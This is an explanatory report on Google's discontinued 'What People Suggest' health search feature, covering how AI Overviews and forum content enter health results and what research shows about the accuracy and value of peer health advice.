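# Google's "What People Suggest": the AI search feature for health advice from other patients, and its removal

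## What the feature was and what happened to it

"What People Suggest" was a Google Search feature that used artificial intelligence (AI) to sort online health discussions into themes. Someone who searched for an illness could see a summary of what other people with that illness recommended, with links to the discussions. Google launched it on mobile devices in the United States on 18 March 2025, the date of that year's Check Up, its annual event for health announcements (Google, 2025). The launch post, *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up*, gives the example of a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise.

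The feature was still running that spring. Michael Howell, then Google's chief clinical officer and later its chief health officer, pulled up its entry on eczema during an interview described in Millenson's *Dr. Google Starts Sharing Regular Folks’ Advice As Chatbots Loom* (2025). At some point afterwards, Google switched the feature off without a public notice that named it. The company's post of 5 November 2025, *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (2025), discussed phasing out search features that few people used but did not mention What People Suggest. The removal became public on Monday 16 March 2026, when the Guardian reported it, citing three people familiar with the decision, and a Google spokesperson confirmed it. KFF Health News included the news in its press digest the same day, in *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From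 Strangers* (2026). Google held its next Check Up a day later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Removes "What People Suggest" Health SERP Feature* (2026).

Google removed the feature months before March 2026, the date many accounts wrongly give. Android Authority's *Google is finally killing its search tool*, for example, says "As of today, that experiment is over." But in *Google scraps 'What people suggest' feature that pulled health tips from Reddit*, Schoon quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the feature "was turned down months ago". If "months" means at least two, Google removed it between the spring of 2025 and the middle of January 2026, less than ten months after launch. Google has given no date, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the removal came before the best-known reports of wrong health answers from Google, which appeared in January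 2026. If it did, those reports cannot have prompted the decision.

### Who writes and who chooses the words on a results page

Google's search results page has several parts that look alike on a phone but work differently. With health advice, it matters who wrote the text in each part and who or what selected it.

For ordinary links, site owners write the pages, and Google's ranking systems determine which to list and in what order. On health topics, those systems favour academic and government sites over commercial ones, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Northwestern University. (An audit sends many queries to a working system and measures its answers from outside.) Earlier research cited there suggests that users look at as few as the first three to five results, so the ranking strongly affects which pages they see. The reader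 still opens a page, sees who publishes it and decides whether to believe it.

A knowledge panel is a box of set facts about a subject, such as an illness. According to Google's *About knowledge panels*, Google's software fills these boxes from sources across the web and sometimes from partner organisations. For common illnesses, Google had a team of physicians compile the facts, and physicians at Google and at the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, checked them. In Britain the panels carry information from the National Health Service website, at first for more than 250 conditions, according to Google's *Get helpful health info from the NHS, right in Search*. In both cases a medical organisation had checked or supplied the text before anyone searched for it. It is less clear how far this is still true. At the 2025 Check Up, Google announced that AI and its ranking systems had let it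 extend "these types of overviews" to thousands more health topics, but it did not specify what doctors had checked.

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above the ordinary links for many searches. A version of Gemini, Google's large language model, writes them. Google's systems decide when one appears and which pages it draws on. Users cannot switch the feature off, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* points them to a "Web" filter that shows only text links. It also warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". In the month What People Suggest launched, Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) said the summaries show only information supported by high-quality web results.

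Agnoli and colleagues tested how well that description fits. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. These questions were long, with a median of 31 words, and the share for everyday searches may well be lower. (The search-data firm Ahrefs put it at 44.1% for medical queries in November 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes ‘What People Suggest,’ Expands Health AI Tools* (2026).) The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages that ranked in the top five ordinary results for the same question, so they relied on a substantially different set of sources. After correcting for the errors of their automatic checker, the researchers estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. In one case, a parent asked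 whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview gave an instruction to keep the child awake that appeared in none of the pages it cited.

In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, AI writes the whole answer and the user can ask further questions. The system divides a question into subtopics, searches for them all at the same time and writes one text from what it finds, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". In March 2025 AI Mode was an opt-in experiment, open first to paying subscribers. By May 2026 it had more than 1 billion monthly users and AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion, according to *I/O 2026*, the edited text of a speech by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026). Google keeps changing the page layout. *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Google was testing a version without the AI Mode tab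 or the box for follow-up questions under AI Overviews.

Forum results can show people health advice from other patients. They consist of user-generated content, which *Driving Online Healthcare Growth Amid the Digital Divide*, a paper on online health care, defines broadly as information that users voluntarily create on digital platforms. In health search, that mostly means posts and comments by ordinary people on sites such as Reddit, Quora and X. Google's systems choose some of these threads to display in a box headed "Discussions and forums". Site owners can help Google's software recognise a forum by adding labels to a page's code, known as structured data, but Google's *New in structured data* (2023) says that the labels do not guarantee a place. A reader who follows a link to a thread can see the advice alongside any objections from other users.

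What People Suggest drew on user-generated content, as the forum results did, but it was closer to AI Overviews in using AI to group and condense the material and do much of the choosing. Howell told Millenson that Gemini scanned the discussions, collected suggestions from people coping with a given condition and sorted them into themes, and that a second, custom-built Gemini application judged whether a claim was likely to help or whether it contradicted medical consensus and could do harm. The suggestions appeared as short linked items in a box some way down the page. For eczema, one item was "colloidal oatmeal", a remedy for itching that Howell could support with a randomised trial. Panels of physicians had rated samples of the output before the launch.

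The feature was hard to classify because it fell between a doctor's statement and a single patient's story. A person who read "colloidal oatmeal" in the box saw a summary of what a number of strangers had written, under Google's heading, and had to click to find out who those strangers were.

### Errors in AI Overviews and errors in What People Suggest

Press coverage confused What People Suggest with AI Overviews from the start. Google's launch post made this easy by covering AI Overviews, knowledge panels and What People Suggest in successive paragraphs under one heading. TechRadar's *Google reveals 6 ways it's using AI to improve health care* presented What People Suggest as a change to AI Overviews. The headline of Al-Sibai's *Google Says Its Error-Ridden “AI Overviews” Will Now Give Health Advice* in effect did the same, and the article also mentioned the AI Overview that had recommended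 glue on pizza. A year later, the headline of eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) again confused the two features by tying the removal to safety, although the article places the wrong medical answers "elsewhere in Search".

The medical errors that journalists reported in January 2026, including advice that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat foods, were in AI Overviews, as TechSpot and Search Engine Journal both correctly state. They are evidence about summaries that a language model writes from web pages. What People Suggest could also have gone wrong, but probably in other ways. A model is unlikely to invent a medical instruction in an item of two or three words, but such an item could easily repeat a popular mistake or omit the circumstances in which a sound tip worked.

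For the same reason, the error rates of AI Overviews can't be used to estimate how often What People Suggest would have misled people. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against marking schemes that physicians had written for each question. Where a scheme anticipated a particular inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. That is a serious result for AI Overviews, but What People Suggest showed tips from forums and had its own filters and list of barred subjects, so its error rate could have been different.

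Searches of the open web, preprint archives and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, found no documented error or injury from What People Suggest itself. The searches did not cover databases of AI incidents, so a report may exist there.

Hardly anyone outside Google could examine the feature, so this silence doesn't show that it had a clean record. Al-Sibai could not get it to appear in the Google app or on the web. Millenson repeatedly had trouble, even with the queries Howell had used. Google showed the box only on phones in one country, left it out of results for emergencies such as heart attacks, and removed it within months. An outside team can measure AI Overviews by sending thousands of questions, because nearly all of them return an overview. The same method would have yielded very little for a box that seldom appeared.

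While the feature was live, people's objections were about what might happen. Millenson asked about a person looking for alternative cancer treatments or wondering whether vitamin A prevents measles, and Google answered that it had designed the screening to keep out such advice. Danny Sands, an internist and co-founder of the Society for Participatory Medicine, told Millenson he doubted that advice with a lot of online support is always wise. He recommended established patient communities, where members correct one another. A filter for dangerous claims does not fully address Sands's concern, because popular, harmless advice can still be ineffective.

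The evidence on whether such a feature was risky is therefore indirect, and consists of what studies have found about advice from other patients and what happens to that advice when AI condenses it. Google said it removed the feature to simplify the results page, and its spokesperson denied that quality or safety had played any part, but the post the company pointed to doesn't mention the feature. It is also unclear whether the function ended or moved to another part of the page. Android Authority concluded that AI would no longer summarise crowd-sourced medical advice in Google Search and that readers would have to look for personal stories themselves. However, in the statement confirming the removal, Google's spokesperson said the company was still helping people find health information from "forums with first-person perspectives".

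## How forum posts entered Google's health results, 2015 to early 2025

In the decade before What People Suggest, Google followed two policies on health information that were in tension. It prominently featured facts that doctors had checked, and it held health pages to a stricter standard than most other pages. It also began to give more weight to people writing about their own lives, many of them on forums. Google explained each step, and it wrote rules for web pages that were meant to reconcile the two policies.

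### Doctor-checked panels and a stricter standard for health pages

Google announced its doctor-checked knowledge panels on 10 February 2015. They improved on plainer boxes from December 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Health & Medical Queries Get Vastly Updated Knowledge Graph Look* (2015). A panel listed the typical symptoms and treatments of an illness, how common it was, whether it was contagious and what ages it affected. Google said it introduced the panels because people needed such facts faster. In Google's *A remedy for your health-related questions*, the employee announcing the panels described struggling to find urgent information after an infant son fell off a hotel bed in rural Vermont. According to the post, one in 20 Google searches was about health.

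An average of 11.1 doctors reviewed each fact in these boxes, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Introduces Rich Medical Content Into Knowledge Graph*. When the boxes reached India in 2016, after the United States and Brazil, Google had two Indian hospital groups review the content and asked community health workers whether people would find it useful (Google, 2016). Doctors could check a fixed list of facts about a limited number of illnesses this way, but not the whole web, so ordinary results needed a more general standard.

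Google calls that standard "Your Money or Your Life". It was already in the 160-page rating guidelines that Search Engine Journal summarised in 2015, and it covers topics on which a bad page could seriously damage someone's health, finances or safety. Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) offer two tests: whether a careful person would turn to experts to prevent harm, and whether even minor inaccuracies could hurt someone. Advice on when to go to the emergency room clearly falls under the standard, while advice on how often to wash jeans does not. Advice on how often to replace a toothbrush might, although friends discuss it casually and a slightly wrong answer is unlikely to matter. Health topics therefore vary in how clearly they fall under the standard, and tips from other patients can be almost anywhere in that range.

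Search quality raters apply the standard. Google had about 16,000 of them in 2023, according to its overview of the programme, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). They work for outside companies and must pass a test on the guidelines. For a typical task, Google assigns a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches to a group of raters. For each page in the results, a rater identifies the page's purpose, checks whether it could cause harm, and rates it on a scale from Lowest to Highest. A harmful page gets the lowest rating whatever its other merits. The rater also scores how well the result meets the need behind the search. In some tasks, raters compare two sets of results, one with a proposed ranking change and one without, and explain which they prefer.

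Google uses the ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems are working, and it uses rated pages as good and bad examples when improving them, so a low rating does not push a page down the results. Practical Ecommerce quotes Google comparing the scores to the feedback cards a restaurant gets from diners. The same article points out that Google executives have given conflicting accounts of how the guidelines relate to ranking. In 2022 Hyung-Jin Kim, a vice president of search, called the guidelines' criteria for expertise and trust a "core part", while in 2024 Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, wrote that they had never been a ranking factor. Both statements could be true if the criteria influence which ranking changes Google adopts but are not part of the ranking formula. The guidelines are therefore good evidence of what Google wanted from health pages, but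 weaker evidence of what people saw when they searched for an illness.

### Experience as a mark of quality

Google valued patients' stories before it made "experience" a formal criterion. In its December 2019 guidelines, Google (2019) told raters to credit ordinary people with "everyday expertise" in what they had lived through, even on serious health topics. Its example was a forum where people described how long their relatives had lived with liver cancer. Specific medical advice still had to come from health professionals.

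At that time raters assessed expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, which the search industry shortened to E-A-T. In December 2022 Google added experience, making it E-E-A-T. The new criterion is how much first-hand knowledge a page's creator has of its subject, for example from having used a product or visited a place (Google, 2022). Google hoped the revision would "better capture the nuances of how people look for information" (quoted by Webfor, a marketing agency). The revision added 11 pages to the guidelines, according to Search Engine Land's *E-E-A-T and major updates to Google’s quality rater guidelines* (2022). The revision also put trust above the other three criteria, and a new table separated the health and money topics where experience is enough from those that need an expert.

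The first example in the table in the March 2024 edition is trouble sleeping during pregnancy. People who have been through it can give useful advice on arranging pillows, but information on which sleeping medicines are safe should come from experts. For liver cancer, a respectful forum discussion about coping with treatment counts as valuable experience, but information on treatment options and the life expectancy under each should come from experts. First-hand accounts on such topics can earn a high rating only if they are trustworthy, safe and consistent with well-established expert consensus.

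Medical authority could therefore still overrule personal accounts, at least on paper. But the line between experience and advice is hard to apply. The 2024 guidelines, for example, give the highest rating to a question-and-answer page on how long most cancer patients live, where people without medical training describe how long a loved one survived. Google says the page is about experience and does not give medical advice. But someone who searches for that question may well want a prognosis, and the table leaves life expectancy to experts.

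Other cases are easy. A page about chest pain and smoking gets the lowest rating because one reply suggested switching to marijuana and another said it was fine to keep smoking and take aspirin for the pain. The harder cases fall in between, where someone tells a true story about their own illness that includes a tip about what to take or do.

In November 2023 Google (2023) expanded its instructions for rating forum pages but said the update involved no major shift. Under the version in force in spring 2024, raters judge a thread from a visitor's point of view, accept usernames in place of real names, and count replies as part of the main content. They can often assess a poster's knowledge from the posts themselves or from what other members say about it. Raters score the whole discussion, including corrections, so an AI system that extracts one comment omits much of what the rater relied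 on.

### The Perspectives filter and the Reddit agreement

The Perspectives filter, announced on 10 May 2023, changed the results page itself, whereas the guidelines affected how Google measured its results. Clark (2023) wrote in *Learn from others’ experiences with more perspectives on Search* that there was now a great deal of information to sort through, and many facts and perspectives to weigh when making a decision. Google said in its announcement, as quoted by Nieman Lab, that the filter would appear when a search "might benefit from the experiences of others". Tapping it brought up videos, images and posts that people had shared on forums and social media. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reported that Google formally launched the filter in late June 2023 for English searches in the United States, on the mobile web and in the Google app.

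Outside observers also saw other motives. The search consultant Gabe wrote in *Analysis of Google's Perspectives Filter and Carousel* that many people were already adding "Reddit" to their searches to find personal recommendations, and that Google recognised this as a failure of its own results. Nieman Lab noted that TikTok and Instagram were taking search share from Google. These explanations are consistent with Google's own, since a company that is losing searches to other people's posts has good reason to show more of them.

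Later in 2023 Google changed its ranking to show more first-person perspectives across Search, not only to people who tapped the filter, according to Google's *New ways to find just what you need on Search*. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has since explained in an interview covered by Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid* that the company makes such adjustments by asking users what they want, running an experiment and watching how they behave. The system then learns from that behaviour. This is a sensible way to find out whom people want to hear from, but on a health question the account they prefer may not be the most accurate one, so the two policies could conflict.

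On 22 February 2024, Google and Reddit announced a licensing agreement that gave Google a direct feed of Reddit's posts and comments, which it could display in its products and use to train AI models. Reuters put the price at about $60 million a year. Google said it made the deal because people increasingly used its search engine to find helpful material on Reddit, such as product recommendations and travel advice. It also said the feed would supply fresher information and help its systems interpret it. The feed made Reddit posts easier for Google to use, but Reddit threads had already appeared in its search results for years. Google said the agreement did not change how it used pages that were already public.

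Google's health staff still emphasised medical evidence. At the Check Up event the following month, the search updates covered finding images that match a skin condition and adding diagrams of symptoms from high-quality sources. Google's *How we're using AI to connect people to health information* used the phrase "evidence-based information" and did not mention forums.

### Glue on pizza and the limits of May 2024

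Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, after announcing the launch at I/O, its annual developer conference. Within days, people were sharing strange answers on social media. In the most famous one, a search about cheese that would not stick to pizza returned an overview that suggested, among other tips, adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce to make it tackier.

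People soon matched this to a Reddit comment posted about eleven years earlier. The commenter had recommended the same quantity of Elmer's glue for extra tackiness and said any non-toxic glue would work. Someone reading the thread would have seen a joke by an anonymous user. The overview repeated the quantity and the detail about non-toxic glue, but listed the tip alongside ordinary cooking advice without indicating that it was a joke.

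Google's systems found a page on the right subject, and the language model restated its advice fairly closely, but nothing in the process detected that the writer was joking. Requiring an AI answer to rest on a source gives no protection when the source is wrong or insincere. The licensing agreement may have played no part, since the comment had been on a public page for years.

Reid responded at the end of the month in Google's *AI Overviews*. She gave much the same explanation, writing that the summaries generally do not make things up and that errors usually come from a misread query, a missed nuance of language or a lack of good material. She attributed the glue answer to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", without naming Reddit. An overview on how many rocks to eat drew instead on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website,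 and hardly anyone had asked Google that question before. Reid also wrote that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that seemed to show dangerous answers about depression and smoking while pregnant.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries and limited the use of satire and humour. It stopped overviews from appearing for some kinds of query where they had not proved helpful. Two of the changes bear directly on What People Suggest:

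- Google limited the use of user-generated content "in responses that could offer misleading advice".
- For health, where it said it already had strong guardrails, it added "triggering refinements", meaning tighter rules on when an overview appears at all.

Neither change banned forum material from health answers. Google did not explain how its systems would decide that a response could mislead, so outsiders had no clear way to check whether the first limit was working. The health refinements governed whether an overview appeared, and Google did not say that they also restricted the overview's sources. As far as the published description goes, health overviews could still include forum material.

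The post also gave few numbers. Google reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers content that is harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, but an answer can be wrong without breaking them. Google said overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it had long shown above the ordinary links, but gave no accuracy rate for either. The technology news site 404 Media discussed the post as "Google's excuses" in its *Behind the Blog*.

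### A health feature built on forum posts

When Google announced these limits in May 2024, it treated forum posts as a risk in AI answers and health as a subject that needed extra care. Ten months later, it launched What People Suggest, which applied AI to forum posts about health.

The best defence of Google is that presenting something as other people's opinion differs from stating it as fact. The glue tip was misleading because the overview presented a stranger's comment as an instruction from Google. Under a heading such as "What People Suggest", with a link to the discussion, readers would have known that it came from somebody on the internet and could have looked at the thread. Google had asked its raters to make a similar distinction since at least 2019. Reid had also called forums "a great source of authentic, first-hand information", and the limit announced in the same post applied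 to answers that could mislead. Google took the same approach again in May 2026, when it added forum quotes to its AI answers and labelled them with the writer or community (PPC Land, 2026). On this view Google was consistent, because it restricted forum posts only where readers might mistake them for facts.

This defence is reasonable, and it answers the charge that Google simply reversed itself. But readers can learn only where a tip came from by looking at its label, not whether it is right or suits their own case. Google's rating guidelines dealt with that problem by accepting personal accounts of coping with an illness and leaving treatment advice to experts. What People Suggest did not fit neatly into either category. The launch example, how people with arthritis exercise, is fairly close to the pillow advice for pregnancy. Colloidal oatmeal for eczema is a treatment, though a trial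 supports its use.

The guidelines also list "a summary of the perspectives of others", such as a digest of other people's product reviews, as an example of low originality. Google wrote that rule for web publishers, not its own search features, but the same reasoning applies to a box that reduced patients' accounts to a few words.

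## What studies show about health advice from other patients

Under Google's rating guidelines, patients are good sources on coping with an illness, while advice on treating it should come from experts. Research on peer advice broadly supports this distinction, but many patients go online to ask each other for a diagnosis or a treatment.

### What patients want from one another

Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,111 American adults for the Pew Research Center in October 2025 for *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* They found that 66% get health information at least sometimes from people with a similar health issue. This includes conversations with friends and relatives, since the question was not limited to the internet. Only 22% of those who use this source call it extremely or very accurate, compared with 65% for health care providers.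 But 51% of adults think it is highly important that a source has personal experience of the problem.

People evidently value their peers for qualities other than accuracy. In the same survey, people with a similar health issue ranked second to health care providers for being easy to understand (44%) and for giving personalised information (29%).

The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 60% use social media for health information at least occasionally and 31% at least once a month. Of these users, 36% said learning from people with the same condition or similar experiences was a major reason, and another 41% said it was a minor one. Together, these two groups make up roughly 46% of all adults. Among uninsured users, 32% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't afford one. Only 36% of users check what they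 find with a health professional every time or most of the time.

Far fewer people take part in the discussions. In *Digital health technology burden and frustration among patients with multimorbidity*, Chen and Ye (2026) analysed 2024 national survey data from 3,753 adults with diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease or lung disease. Of these, 77.3% had never interacted on social media with people who had similar health issues, and about 10% did so a few times a month or more. The two surveys asked different questions two years apart, but a plausible reading is that many people read other patients' posts and few reply or write their own.

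Patients also have more reason to ask each other about illnesses that doctors understand poorly than about high blood pressure, which has standard treatments that any family doctor can prescribe. In a German survey of people with long COVID, chronic fatigue syndrome or a syndrome following COVID vaccination, about 90% of each group used online forums or self-help groups, according to *Medical invalidation is associated with structural barriers in postacute immune mediated syndromes*.

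People ask other patients for company and practical help as well as medical advice. The review *Effectiveness and Experiences of Online Mental Health Peer Support for Young People* describes young people who felt closer to others with similar difficulties, became less isolated and learned ways to manage stress. *Empowerment of patients in online discussions about medicine use* records people asking about doses, diagnoses and alternatives to a drug they were taking.

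In a 2019 research letter in the medical journal JAMA, Alicia Nobles of the University of California, San Diego, and her colleagues examined a Reddit forum on sexually transmitted diseases that held 16,979 posts. They found that 58% of posts asked other users for a diagnosis, according to MDedge's *Requests for crowd diagnoses of STDs common on social media*. Contemporary OB/GYN gives a confidence interval of 54% to 63%, which implies that the team coded a sample of about 500 posts rather than the whole archive. Almost a third of the requests included a picture, and a fifth came from people who wanted a second opinion on a diagnosis from a health professional.

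The attractions of crowd diagnosis include anonymity and speed, with a median wait of 3.04 hours for a first reply. But the crowds were very small, with an average of 1.7 replies per request.

### Evidence that peer support helps

In *The effects of digital peer support interventions on physical and mental health*, Yeo, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) pooled 47 studies of physical health and 73 of mental health. They expressed the results as standardised mean differences, which are the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. This makes results from studies that used different scales comparable.

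The pooled effect was 0.35 for physical health (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.41) and 0.53 for mental health (0.46 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with peer support did better than about 64% of people without it on physical health, and about 70% on mental health. Yeo and colleagues call the mental health effect large, although by the more common convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

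Informal support from people with similar concerns had a bigger effect on mental health (0.74) than support from trained peers (0.37), and an effect comparable to that of online support from professionals (0.60). This suggests that shared experience has value of its own. The mental health benefit weakened over time, but the physical health benefit lasted.

Forums did less well than apps, social networks and video calls, where people interact more. Forums had an effect size of 0.20 on physical health and 0.21 on mental health, which would put the average participant ahead of about 58% of people without support. The other formats all had effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.42. These figures are rough, because every type of platform in the mental health breakdown fell below the overall average of 0.53, which cannot happen if the breakdown covers all the same studies and uses the same calculation.

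Some of the studies had no control group and only compared participants before and after. These may overstate the benefit, because people often seek support when they feel at their worst and would have improved anyway. Yeo and colleagues checked for this and found no significant difference between study designs, though for physical health the result was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). They also set out to study healthy people rather than those with a diagnosed condition, so their findings may not apply to users of What People Suggest, which was for people searching for information about an illness.

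Evidence on diagnosed patients is weaker. *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* reviewed studies of outpatients and found no significant effect on their satisfaction with services (0.13, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.43). The estimate for engagement with treatment was 1.75, but its interval ran from −1.95 to 5.44, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. The review did find short-term benefits. One of its studies reported less depression and anxiety after crowdsourced peer support, though the effects over time were limited. In another study, participation fell sharply after three weeks.

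Online peer support probably helps a little for a limited time, more with mood than with physical health. But the people in these studies joined a programme and exchanged messages with others, often for weeks. Someone who reads "colloidal oatmeal" in a box on a results page doesn't exchange messages with anyone, and the AI summary also removes most of the patients' first-hand voice. The trials are therefore very weak evidence for a list of tips taken from patient communities, even though they are good evidence for the communities themselves.

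### How often the advice is wrong

Researchers who have checked forum advice disagree about how good it is, partly because they looked at different illnesses and used different standards.

Results are more reassuring for common conditions with well-known treatments. Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, assessed 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Most of the information was of reasonable quality, according to the summary in *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In the study of talk about medicines, most posts were harmless and users often sent each other back to a doctor. One person who asked about insulin that had become too warm was told, "When in doubt, just throw it away." Users in that study seldom gave sources for their claims.

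Farrell (2018) found worse results for parents' forums in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*. She chose two forums because they kept appearing in Google results for five common childhood complaints, so Google users were likely to find their advice. She compared six months of this advice with evidence-based medical references, and found that 54.1% agreed with the references on one forum and 47.2% on the other. The rest was not necessarily false, since such references don't cover every home remedy, but parents could not assume that a given tip was supported by evidence.

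The most worrying errors involve symptoms that need urgent attention. *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* describes many potentially harmful replies on a forum about digestive illness. Some disregarded warning signs, which could delay a cancer diagnosis. The researchers could not tell what the people who asked did afterwards.

Diagnosis over the internet is hard even for specialists. In the dermatology study, board-certified dermatologists reviewed 300 Reddit posts from people seeking advice about their skin and agreed with each other on the diagnosis only 52.3% of the time. The researchers attributed the disagreement to poor pictures and short case histories. Amateurs are unlikely to do better from the same posts. Nobles and her colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the diagnoses in their study, but they warned that a wrong diagnosis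 could lead someone to pass on an infection, and that other readers might apply it to themselves.

A widely cited study of cancer misinformation has limited relevance to advice from other patients because it examined popular articles. In *Cancer Misinformation and Harmful Information on Facebook and Other Social Media* (2022), Johnson and colleagues had experts review 200 of the most popular articles on the four most common cancers. The experts judged that 32.5% contained misinformation and 30.5% contained harmful information. Of the 65 articles with misinformation, 50 were also harmful. Ben-Ari's *Addressing the Challenges of Cancer Misinformation on Social Media* describes one popular story that claimed swallowing cannabis oil could cure metastatic lung cancer.

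The study looked at articles from news outlets, blogs, crowdfunding sites and other sources that people had shared on social media. It didn't look at patients' own comments, so the figure of a third doesn't measure how often patients' advice is wrong. Harmful articles had a median of 2,300 likes, shares and other engagements, compared with 1,500 for safe ones. If the same is true of patients' posts, a system that favours popular suggestions will tend to pick up some of the bad ones. Danny Sands had this worry about What People Suggest.

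It is much harder to say how many people bad advice has injured. Cole and colleagues noted that systematic reviews had found few documented cases of harm directly caused by poor health information online. If serious harm were common, there would probably be more documented cases. But people who follow bad advice at home and slowly get worse may never tell a doctor where they got it.

In *Online peer support in rheumatology*, a study of patients' and clinicians' experiences, clinicians described patients who had disregarded medical advice because of misinformation from support groups. One rheumatologist mentioned exaggerated fears that hydroxychloroquine, a common rheumatology drug, causes loss of sight. Patients had benefited from their peers' experience, but found it hard to tell personal stories from advice for everyone in the groups. How often this happened varied with the platform and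 how well moderators ran it.

### Who posts and who stays silent

Readers can misjudge a remedy even if every post about it is truthful, because the people who post are not a random sample of those who tried it. In Chen and Ye's analysis, 84% of adults with a chronic condition had never shared personal health information on social media. The posts readers see come from the remaining 16% and depend on why those people chose to write.

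Suppose 1,000 people try a remedy: 300 improve, 100 get worse and 600 notice no change. People with good news are keener to share it, so 10% of those who improved post about the remedy, compared with 2% of those who got worse. Those who noticed no change don't post. Readers then see 30 good reports and 2 bad ones, so 94% of the reports are favourable. But only 75% of the 400 people who noticed a change improved, as did only 30% of everyone who tried the remedy.

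The ratio of good to bad posts is the ratio of improved to worsened people multiplied by how much more likely the improved are to post. Here that is 3 × 5, or 15 to 1. The same bias can make a remedy look harmful. If people who got worse were angry and posted at 10%, while the others posted at 2%, readers would see 6 good reports and 10 bad ones for a remedy with the same results. This could partly explain why frightening stories about a drug circulate in support groups.

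A reader can't correct for this because the 32 posts don't show how many people tried the remedy or how likely each group was to write. More posts wouldn't help. If 100,000 people used the remedy and posted at the same rates, there would be 3,000 good reports and 200 bad ones, which is still 94% favourable but much more persuasive. A summary that described the remedy as popular would match the posts but still mislead readers about the remedy.

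Even if all 1,000 people posted, readers could not tell whether the remedy worked without knowing what happened to similar people who did not take it. Perhaps 300 of the 1,000 would have improved anyway, since many illnesses come and go and people tend to try something new when they feel worst.

### The lithium study

Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body, once made that comparison themselves. A small Italian trial had reported that lithium carbonate, a drug for bipolar disorder, might halt the disease. It compared 16 patients taking both lithium and riluzole, an established ALS drug, with 28 taking riluzole alone. The trial was weak evidence, but people with a rapidly fatal illness had good reason not to wait for a better one.

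Many patients persuaded their doctors to prescribe lithium. Within six months, 160 patients had gathered online to track their disease, the lithium levels in their blood and their side effects, according to *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* In the interview *Video Q&A*, Paul Wicks calls this "participant-led research", in which patients do some of the work of trained scientists.

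Much of the data was on PatientsLikeMe, a website where members record their treatments, symptoms and outcomes and look for others like themselves. It had more than 125,000 members by January 2012, according to *Crowdsourced Health Research Studies*. In 2011, Wicks and his colleagues published an analysis that matched the lithium users with members whose disease had followed a similar course but who had not taken the drug. They found that lithium had no effect.

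If the same patients had only posted their impressions on a forum, lithium could easily have appeared to work. ALS progresses at different speeds, so some people on lithium were bound to decline slowly, and they might well have credited the drug. In the matched comparison, each of them could be compared with people who had been declining just as slowly without lithium.

The records also followed members over time on a common scale, so someone who got worse counted as much as someone with good news. This only works if patients can rate themselves reliably. *Online assessment of ALS functional rating scale compares well to in-clinic evaluation* (Maier, Holm and colleagues, 2012) tested this on a separate German website by comparing 127 patients' online ratings of their own abilities with assessments in a clinic. The correlation was 0.96, where 1 is the highest possible value. Patients could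 still have rated themselves a little too generously, but the comparison between users and non-users of lithium would be fair if both groups did so equally.

Patients also knew they were taking lithium, and presumably many hoped it would work, which would tend to raise their ratings. Finding no effect is therefore more convincing than finding a modest benefit would have been.

Researchers can only match people on things they have recorded. *Drug repurposing in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS)* describes early surveillance studies that suggested statins, which lower cholesterol, raised the risk of ALS, but overlooked a link between the disease and cholesterol itself. The PatientsLikeMe result could also have been wrong if patients who chose lithium differed from the others in some unrecorded way.

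Random assignment deals with this problem because chance determines who gets the drug. *Lithium in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (LiCALS)* (2013) describes a trial at ten British centres that randomly assigned patients to lithium or an identical-looking placebo for 18 months and compared how many survived. Neither the patients nor the staff assessing them knew who was taking which. Several such trials confirmed that lithium did not help, as the patients' own data had suggested earlier.

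Patients' enthusiasm for sharing data also had a downside. Some people in randomised trials later compared side effects online to work out who was on the real drug, which undermines the blinding that makes such trials trustworthy.

### Questions that first-hand accounts can answer

The lithium study shows that patients' reports can answer a question about treatment when someone collects them systematically and adds a comparison group. Forum posts lack both, even when they are grouped into themes. Readers can still learn a good deal from the posts, but this limits what they can learn.

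A single honest account can show that something is possible. It can tell a person starting a drug about a side effect to mention to the doctor, or describe what the weeks after an operation were like for one patient. Several accounts together can show a range of experiences, though not how common each one is. They are also a good source of practical ideas that a reader can test quickly, cheaply and safely, such as a way of opening jars with stiff hands.

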